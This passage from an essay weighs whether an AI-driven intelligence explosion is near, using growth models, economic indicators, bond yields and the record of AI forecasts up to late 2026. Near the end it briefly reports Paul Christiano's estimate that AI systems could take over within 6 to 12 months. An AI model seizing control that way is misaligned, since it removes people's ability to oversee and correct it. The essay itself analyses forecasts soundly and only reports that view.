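Physical limits eventually stop every such process, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must fall below 1 as software approaches those limits. Present machines are far from the known limits on computing. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, while an Nvidia H100 uses over 200 million times as much energy for each calculation. Each calculation erases many bits, so the true gap is smaller, though still large, and real chips may never get close to the limit. Nobody knows how much more efficient AI software can become on a fixed stock of chips, and that limit could be much closer.

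Shortages of chips, electricity and money are more immediate. The computing used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which can't last long if spending has to grow nearly as fast. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These shortages would delay an intelligence explosion that needs more chips, but they would prevent one by 2036 only if AI researchers couldn't make progress without more chips.

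Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Where a computer can check the answers, models can get round this by practising on problems they generate themselves. AI research suits this method better than biology does, because an AI agent can change a training program and measure the result within hours, whereas a drug trial takes years. Progress could then be much faster in programming and mathematics than in medicine.

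Some steps in AI research also take time however clever the researchers are. Ord shows that if there is a minimum time between generations of AI, a formula can't reach infinity at any date, no matter how large each improvement is. Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, so better software would have to be put to use in the research much faster than new training runs allow. They suggest that companies could keep improving the same model after its main training, but they don't know how far that can go.

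Waiting for training runs would slow the process less than one might expect. With the same values of a and b, if improved software is put to use in the research only once every three months, the tenfold speed-up comes after a little over two years instead of 17 months.

A delay of that length hardly affects whether a singularity will come by 2036. Suppose AI takes over all AI research at the start of 2030. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, progress would be ten times as fast by mid-2031, or by some time in 2032 if every improvement had to wait for a training run. If a were 0.6 and b were 0.5, progress would not reach that speed until early 2035. But if experiments need as many chips as Ho and Whitfill's intermediate case implies, r is below 1, and the feedback alone would never produce that speed-up.

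## Do economic figures show an approaching singularity?

If AI sets off a singularity, its effects should eventually show up in output, wages and investment, which government statisticians have tracked for decades. Economists have two reasons to expect growth to rise when machines can replace workers.

One limit on growth is that firms can buy more machines but can't produce more workers. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine therefore has fewer workers to run it and adds less than the one before. Machines that could do all the work, as in the self-replicating economy that Binder modelled, would remove that limit. If the machines also kept improving, the growth rate would rise.

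The other reason is that a richer economy can pay for more research, which produces more ideas, though this effect weakens as discoveries get harder to make.

### Growth eras and growth curves

Economic growth has sped up greatly before. Hanson divides history into three eras, each with a fairly steady growth rate. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people hunted and gathered, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. The first transition made growth about 280 times as fast, and the second about 60 times. A third of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But two transitions are too few to show whether or when a third will come.

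David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), instead fitted a single accelerating curve to estimates of world output over 12,000 years, using a version of the hyperbolic equation that allows for random shocks. His median date for infinite output was 2047, though he didn't take the infinity literally. The essay *1960* claims that an economist in ancient Egypt or Victorian England who drew such a graph would also have predicted the early twenty-first century.

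Like von Foerster's population formula, Roodman's curve requires growth to keep rising, but world growth fell from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. Estimates of ancient output are mostly population estimates multiplied by a guess at what people needed to survive, so they add little to the population record. A commenter in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Roodman's model leaves out the tendency of slow periods to persist. The commenter thought this should delay the date by at least 20 to 40 years, which would mean 2067 at the earliest.

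In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) offers an explanation for both the long acceleration in growth and its end. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The move to smaller families broke that loop, and output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. AI could restore the loop, because an economy can use extra output to build machines that produce ideas, even if families stay small.

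Ordinary growth today is evidence against Roodman's curve, on which growth should already be climbing. It is much weaker evidence about Hanson's eras, because growth in each era stayed steady until the next transition. It also counts against Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which implied American growth of at least 3.5% a year from about 2002, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*. Between then and 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

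### What Nordhaus tested

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus of Yale, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for signs that might appear before growth takes off. He had already set out the model and results in a draft revised in January 2017.

William Nordhaus noted that the cost of computing had fallen by an average of 53% a year since 1940. He argued that this doesn't guarantee faster economic growth, because people also need food, energy and materials.

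The key parameter in his model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another. Suppose computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If firms then use over 1% more computing per worker, the elasticity is above one, and computing takes a growing share of their spending. The economy then depends more and more on its fastest-improving input. If firms use less than 1% more, computing's share shrinks towards zero, and growth comes to depend on the inputs that improve slowly.

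Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, machines that improve by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth became extremely rapid after about 70 years, although the pace of innovation never changed. Workers' share of income shrank towards zero, but total income grew so fast that wages were rising by 200% a year in year 80.

He then looked for signs of this process in American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015. He defined the singularity as the point at which growth passes 20% a year. In his simulation, this happened when capital's share of income passed 80%.

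- **Elasticity above one.** Studies put the elasticity between capital and labour close to one, and the evidence could not show which side of one it was on.
- **Rising productivity growth.** Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra labour and capital don't explain. Its growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014.
- **A rising share of income for capital.** This share had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. Starting from about 40%, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years.
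- **Capital growing ever faster than output.** The stock of capital had instead been falling slowly relative to output since 1960.
- **A rising share of information capital.** Software and other information capital made up a growing part of all capital, but at that pace would take more than a century to dominate it.
- **Hidden productivity gains.** Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. If computing was improving businesses in ways that statisticians missed, productivity should have been rising quickly in the industries that use it. Nordhaus found no broad rise.

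The forum discussion lists two more signs from the published version, a steep fall in the price of capital goods and accelerating wages, but neither had appeared.

In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson said Nordhaus's study set a good standard and asked whether anyone had a simple singularity model that fit the data better. But the study's far-off dates come from extending straight lines, and capital's share doesn't follow a straight line in Nordhaus's own model. Faster growth builds up capital faster, which makes capital's share rise faster. If this mechanism is at work, a straight line through its slow early years probably gives a date that is too late.

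The tests also cover only one route to a singularity, in which machines replace labour across the economy. A laboratory could automate AI research without noticeably changing capital's share of American income. Nordhaus claimed only a "tentative conclusion", according to an extract in *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), and hoped the tests would give early warning.

### The same signs in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests monthly. On 1 July 2026, two of its twelve indicators showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" overall.

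| Sign | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's reading, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity above one | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, reaching 80% around 2100 | Strong |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | No | Not tracked |
| Information capital's share rising | Yes, but over a century away | One strong, two mild |
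| Hidden productivity gains | No | Not tracked |

The strong readings are weaker evidence than their label suggests. For each indicator, the lab simulated the values it would expect if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level with its usual ups and downs. A reading above 80% of the simulated values counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% counts as strong. Two or three of the twelve indicators should therefore reach at least "mild" by chance. Six have, but an indicator that was already rising before 2019 can score well just by continuing to rise. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were already rising before 2019.

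Capital's share of income has risen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of income in American business at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. That leaves about 46% for capital, close to the level implied by Nordhaus's slow trend.

The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because its meaning is unclear. Machines that no longer needed workers might eventually produce more output per unit of capital, so the ratio could fall during a real singularity. This makes one of Nordhaus's negative results less informative.

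One measure the lab added traces each dollar spent on a product back through the whole supply chain and adds up the share that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. This share would be 100% in a fully self-replicating robot economy, because nobody would earn wages at any stage. For electronics, it is flat or slightly falling.

Economic growth looks ordinary. The American economy grew by 2.8% in 2024 and a little over 2% in 2025. Labour productivity rose at an annual rate of more than 4% in the middle of 2025, but quarterly figures vary a lot, and the lab found no departure from recent levels. Phil Trammell, an economist on the project, wrote in an earlier version of the tracker that there is "still little evidence for a rapid wave of automation" in such data.

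### What lenders seem to expect

Long-term interest rates depend on what lenders expect, whereas output figures describe the past. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if people expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high, whether people expected it to make them rich or kill them. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and those who expect to die before then have even less. Borrowers would have to offer higher rates to persuade either group to lend.

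A standard formula for this is

r = ρ + θg + m,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption and m is the yearly risk of extinction. The number θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and nobody expects extinction, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% gives 31%.

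When the three economists first published the argument, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

The yield on ten-year American government bonds that protect lenders against inflation rose from a low of about −1% in late 2021 to close to 2% for most of 2025. The Stanford lab now rates this yield as mild evidence for an approaching singularity, where it previously rated it neutral. But the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates sharply to fight inflation, and the yield was higher, at about 4%, in 2000. Heavy borrowing by governments and for data centres can also push rates up, even if lenders don't expect a singularity.

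In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simplest model, this means investors lowered their expectations of growth or came to think extreme outcomes less likely. The study covered few releases, so other economic news could account for some of the movement.

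A bond-market rate of about 2% is good evidence that lenders aren't confident of explosive growth by the mid-2030s, but it doesn't show that they rule it out. Suppose growth stays at 2% for eight years and then jumps to 30% for two, for an average of 7.6% over the decade. If lenders were certain of this and θ were 1, the ten-year rate would be 5.6 points higher than with steady growth. If they gave it a one-in-five chance, the rate would be only about 0.9 points higher, because lenders place little value on being repaid in a future where they are already very rich. A rise that small could easily have another cause.

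Another objection to the formula, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that growth brings new products as well as more of the old ones. Someone who hopes to buy a treatment for ageing in 2036 might save more today. People who fear extinction might save too, because money is useful only in the futures where they survive.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, reached the opposite conclusion about saving. In his model, a household's share of the income from AI depends on its wealth when AI arrives, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. This competition raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. If he is right, low rates are stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon.

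Investors can also be wrong. Anyone who thinks rates are too low can bet on a rise, but they may lose money for years before the bet pays off, most fund managers would lose their clients first, and nobody could collect winnings after an extinction. Still, a trader who foresaw the boom only a year or two before everyone else could make a lot of money, so prices should move at least somewhat in advance.

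### An economy of $44 trillion

Clark's lecture in October 2026 described much faster growth. *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's internal models forecast that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under certain conditions. Clark admitted that this "sounds very outlandish". Asianet Newsable gives current output as $30.77 trillion and calls the forecast an extreme scenario.

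The 43% increase requires growth of 9.4% a year over four years, or 7.4% a year over five if the starting figure is output for 2025. It isn't clear from the news reports whether the $44 trillion is adjusted for inflation. If it isn't, the scenario is much less dramatic, because 2% real growth and 2.5% inflation would bring output to about $38 trillion by 2030 anyway.

Real growth of 9% would be extraordinary for the United States in peacetime. It grew faster during the Second World War and in some years of the recovery from the Depression, when idle workers and factories went back to work. China averaged about 10% a year for three decades, but it could adopt methods that richer countries had already developed. Clark's scenario would need new methods, and he said it assumed that the technology keeps improving and new industries appear. He thought companies and governments could run AI systems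 as extra scientists on thousands of problems at once instead of waiting decades to train more people.

Steady growth of 9% a year would not be a singularity in the economists' sense, but the scenario is useful because it can soon be checked. If real output grew by only 3% in the first of the four years, it would have to grow by 11.6% in each of the other three to match the scenario.

### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

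Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that essential tasks that machines can't improve much may limit the growth of the whole economy. As automated work gets cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on the rest. When farmers became far more productive, for example, food became cheap and agriculture shrank to a small part of rich economies instead of making them grow explosively.

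If the elasticity between tasks is one half, and capital and research stay the same, making tasks cheaper can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − s), where s is those tasks' share of all costs. Output reaches this limit when the tasks become free. Software makes up about 2% of costs, so making it free would raise output by about 2%. To raise output by 43%, as in Clark's scenario, AI would have to do 30% of the economy's work at no cost.

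Models in which extra output funds more investment and research can produce far higher growth. *Eureka all day long* describes one from Epoch AI in which growth passes 20% a year once AI can automate about a third of tasks, and then keeps rising. Ho, who explained the model, called it "definitely wrong" but said it was hard to tell why. Economists think firms would invest less in research than they do in the model, because other firms share the benefits. AI companies tell him the model underestimates the effects of AI that can improve itself.

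Firms must also put AI to use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing new methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations change. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and their work around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If AI had doubled what people got done in those hours, total output would have risen by 3.5% at most.

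AI use has spread since then. The Census Bureau found that 3.7% of American businesses used AI in September 2023 and about 9% in the spring of 2025. In late 2025 it broadened the question from use in producing goods and services to use in any business function, and the share was about 18%. A firm counts as a user even if only one employee drafts letters with a chatbot, so these figures are weak evidence of how much work AI does.

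The comparison with electricity could be misleading, because AI, unlike an electric motor, could help redesign the workplace that uses it. AI agents that could do an office worker's whole job would require less reorganisation than tools that help with parts of it, and founders could build new companies around such agents. But hospitals, courts and power grid operators would still have to decide when to trust them.

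### Could the figures stay ordinary until late?

People who think a singularity is near reply that economic data lag behind technology, and there is a good precedent for this. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. When firms adopt a new technology, they spend money and time on retraining and reorganising. Statisticians count those costs at once but miss much of the value firms are building, so measured productivity can fall before it rises.

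An explosion could also begin too small to notice. Suppose the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, and AI adds 0.1 percentage points in 2026, an amount that then doubles every year. Growth would be 2.4% in 2028 and 3.6% in 2030, still within the range of ordinary good years, but 8.4% in 2032 and 27.6% in 2034, past Nordhaus's threshold. On this path, all his tests of growth and productivity could fail in 2026, eight years before the singularity.

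But a path like that is only a possibility, and we would also see ordinary growth if no singularity were coming. Suppose growth as ordinary as today's had a 95% chance if explosive growth is not coming by 2036, and an 80% chance if it is. Someone who had put the chance of explosive growth by 2036 at 20% should then lower it to about 17%. The same figures would be much stronger evidence against it in 2032, when only a very sudden jump could still bring explosive growth by 2036.

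## How well have people predicted the singularity?

If economic figures can look ordinary until a few years before a singularity, anyone who wants earlier warning has to rely on forecasts. Researchers have published dates for human-level or superhuman AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed.

### Dates that have come due

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Result by November 2026 |
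|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can do | 1985 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level intelligence in supercomputers | 2010 | Wrong, though the hardware was roughly on time |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, no earlier than 2005 and no later than 2030 | 2030 | Open |
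| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI by 2040, far beyond it by 2050 | 2040, 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Human-level AI in 2029, the singularity in 2045 | 2029, 2045 | Open |
| Musk, 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single person | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all people at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | Open |

The last two claims come from Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Markram's promise of a simulated human brain by 2019 also failed.

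All the predictions of human-level AI that have failed were too early, partly because a prediction that is too late can't be proved wrong until human-level AI arrives. A forecast of 2150 may be just as wrong as the ones that have failed.

Good also gave a probability rather than a firm date, so one miss doesn't show that his judgement was poor. Forecasting researchers often score a probability by squaring the difference between it and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 60% scores 0.36 and a forecast of 95% scores 0.90. Researchers can tell good forecasters from lucky ones by averaging these scores over hundreds of questions, but there is only one singularity to predict. Vinge said he would be "surprised" by a date outside his range but gave no probability, so his forecast can't be scored this way.

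### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil has made enough predictions to have a track record. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong, and claimed 86% accuracy by adding the first two groups. Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, later recruited volunteers to grade predictions from the same book. Their verdicts on the predictions for 2009 were split roughly evenly between true and false, and they judged most of those for 2019 to be false.

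The gap comes largely from wording. For example, Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery. He defended this by pointing to devices people carried in their pockets or hung from their belts. A strict grader would object that a phone in a pocket is not embedded in clothing.

The same problem affects his prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In 1950 Turing expected that by about 2000, judges would mistake a computer for a person 30% of the time after five minutes of typed conversation. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. By Turing's standard, a computer passed about 25 years later than he expected and four years earlier than Kurzweil predicted. But the prediction is still open under the rules of Kurzweil's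 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which require each judge to interview each candidate for two hours.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh used Kurzweil's 1999 book as one of five case studies of famous AI predictions. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

### Ninety-five predictions and one spreadsheet column

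*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of AI forecasts. It used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

The forecasts often differed by fifty years or more. Forecasters most often predicted that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the time they were writing, whenever that was. Of the 62 predictions by people Armstrong and Sotala classed as experts, 21 fell in that range, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their timelines followed much the same pattern.

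There are two reasons to expect forecasts of human-level AI to be poor. Experts in any field do well when they make similar judgements repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but people who predict human-level AI get no such feedback. Many of them also assumed that AI would arrive once computers reached a certain power, without showing that it needed no new ideas. Nobody can predict when a missing insight will come in the way that engineers can estimate how long routine work will take.

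The study's most quoted finding, that experts did no better than amateurs, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public database had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing how each person reached a date, in which "expert authority" meant relying on expert intuition without further reasons. As a result, five people, including Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding rested on an error.

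Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' backgrounds, with results given in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

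The groups are small, but people who had chosen to work on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the work because they already believed AGI was close.

Published predictions also come from people with something striking to say. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most of them expected human-level AI to arrive after 2014. They were right, and they outnumbered the known public predictions from before 1980 by about ten to one. But Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to count the whole survey as one prediction. The common claim that computer scientists have always thought AI was twenty years away therefore mostly describes those who published dates.

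Armstrong and Sotala's data don't support another popular claim, that people predict the singularity for just before their own deaths in the hope that it will save them. Kelly named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Kurzweil's date of 2045, when he would be 97, fits it fairly well. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About 20% would have landed that close by chance if the dates had been spread evenly over a fifty-year period around the expected death.

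### Forecasts that were too slow

We should also check sceptics' predictions, although we can test only their narrower claims. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. Hofstadter long thought human-level AI was very far off, and he criticised Kurzweil's forecasts. In 2023 he said that language models had undermined some of his deepest beliefs, and that AI might soon far surpass people.

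Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind is better evidence than another prediction from Kurzweil, because it meant giving up a position he had defended for decades. But in 1979 he wrongly assumed that one impressive skill, world-class chess, required general intelligence, and he could be making the same mistake about language.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best model to score about 13% in June 2022 and 50% in 2025, but it reached 50% in June 2022. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists put the chance of AI winning a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on political and economic questions,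 put it at 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives a more recent example from a 2025 survey. A quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. If OpenAI's solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, holds up, it came 14 years before that date. The Forecasting Research Institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

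Forecasters have underestimated AI progress less consistently outside benchmarks than on them. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating first coding and then AI research, and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, his median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and others on the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The writer suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

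In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, and they raised this to about 75% in July. The score depends heavily on the measure. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one participant pointed out that, by the team's own estimate, AI had sped up research by only 17% as much as they had predicted. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction, and a member of the team replied that revenue had since overtaken it.

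Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't show whose long-range forecast to believe. Epoch AI compared people's forecasts for AI progress in 2025 with the results. People who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could be chance. The two groups often expect similar benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores will lead to, so another year of scores will do little to show which group is right.

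### Forecasts in late 2026

Kurzweil still gives 2045 for the singularity itself. Most other current forecasts are for a kind of AI that might come before it.

In July 2026, the median date for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, was August 2028. To count, a single system must pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and master an old Atari game, among other tasks. The median date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. That question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so poor robot hands could delay this milestone even if AI had taken over all research.

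The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that does better than a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, though reports often leave out this condition. Combining the experts' two medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%).

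*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which AI Impacts carried out in 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. The date moved 13 years earlier in a single year, so the researchers were either responding to ChatGPT, which appeared between the surveys, or very unsure of their dates.

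Few surveys ask directly about an intelligence explosion. In one published in 2017, authors from two major AI conferences rated how likely it was that the argument for one was broadly correct. Of those who replied, 29% called it likely or quite likely, 21% about even, and 50% unlikely or quite unlikely. They answered years before language models could write useful code, so the result is weak evidence of what they would think now. According to *Thousand Authors*, a set of slides on the 2023 survey, researchers still rated AI improving its own design among the least likely of the future abilities they were asked about.

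METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on how AI might speed up AI research. They asked eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters what they would expect after various hypothetical test results. That is enough people to find out where forecasters disagree, but too few to give a reliable date.

### Dates that moved after METR's study

The Metaculus, panel and survey figures all predate METR's November report on Anthropic. Within a week of the report, several professional AI forecasters had moved their predicted dates earlier.

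*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, contains the AI Futures Project's new forecast. Its main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

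They reasoned that if AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up, it alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Only three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then tried several ways of projecting the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |
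| Recent growth in AI's research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they all rely mainly on data from one company, including polls of its staff and ratings by its own models. An error in that data could shift several of the dates in the same direction.

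The first method also treats the 1.7 figure as established. Suppose someone gave a 4% chance to a speed-up that large, and thought METR had a 60% chance of reporting one if it was real and a 5% chance of reporting one by mistake if the true figure was lower. Out of 100 possible worlds, METR correctly reports the speed-up in 2.4 and mistakenly reports it in 4.8. After reading the report, this person should raise the chance that the speed-up is real from 4% to about one in three, which is still far from certain. Anthropic's own similar estimates should raise it further.

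The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but swings of several years within twelve months suggest much more uncertainty than any one of these dates implies.

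In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues that a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. She reasons that progress comes from both better methods and more chips, so if growth in chips hasn't sped up, methods must be improving two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power hasn't sped up, the researchers' work must have increased by the square of that amount, or four to nine times. After allowing for discoveries getting harder, she estimates an increase of about ten times. This makes the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report less surprising. If the gains keep compounding, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

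The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who summarised the reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, was more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasters are using the wrong data, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He says that data published by OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI show AI handling much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. From June to October, the length of task that AI could do inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. This is a serious objection, because research is full of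 untidy tasks. But Naam had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied.

### Why the dates differ by decades

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. A superhuman AI researcher needs to be good at one job, whereas the AI Impacts survey asked about AI that can do every task. Someone could consistently expect the first in 2028 and the second in 2050 if they thought robots would take a long time to develop or AI research would be unusually easy to automate.

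But people also give different dates for nearly the same thing. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked instead when every occupation could be fully automated, they gave a date of 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job. The 69-year gap shows how much the answer depends on whether people are asked about tasks or occupations.

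A change of wording can also mislead readers. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a result that looked like a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain that the scenario would not happen could still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to disagree. The institute corrected its description after readers complained.

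Forecasts also depend on assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody substantially slows AI development, and the 2023 survey's forecasts were conditional on science continuing without disruption. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training and Amodei called for a slower pace, so forecasts that assume uninterrupted development may not match what happens. If the singularity came later than predicted because of a long pause, that would not show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

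Forecasts also depend on who makes them. People who frequently publish updated timelines mostly entered the field because they thought transformative AI might come soon. Surveys of AI researchers reach a broader group, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that these surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field. Superforecasters have proven records, but mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two and resemble past events.

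### What the forecasters stand to gain

The people with the best information about AI progress usually work for companies that benefit when investors believe progress is fast. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, about two weeks after METR's report. Its staff and founders also own shares. Outsiders can allow for this incentive by giving less weight to vague claims and checking the precise ones.

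In 2025 Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, which is now close. It meant, roughly, AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credited the company for making a prediction at all, restated it in testable terms and judged it unlikely to come true. That judgment still looks right, since Anthropic itself says its models are weak at choosing research goals.

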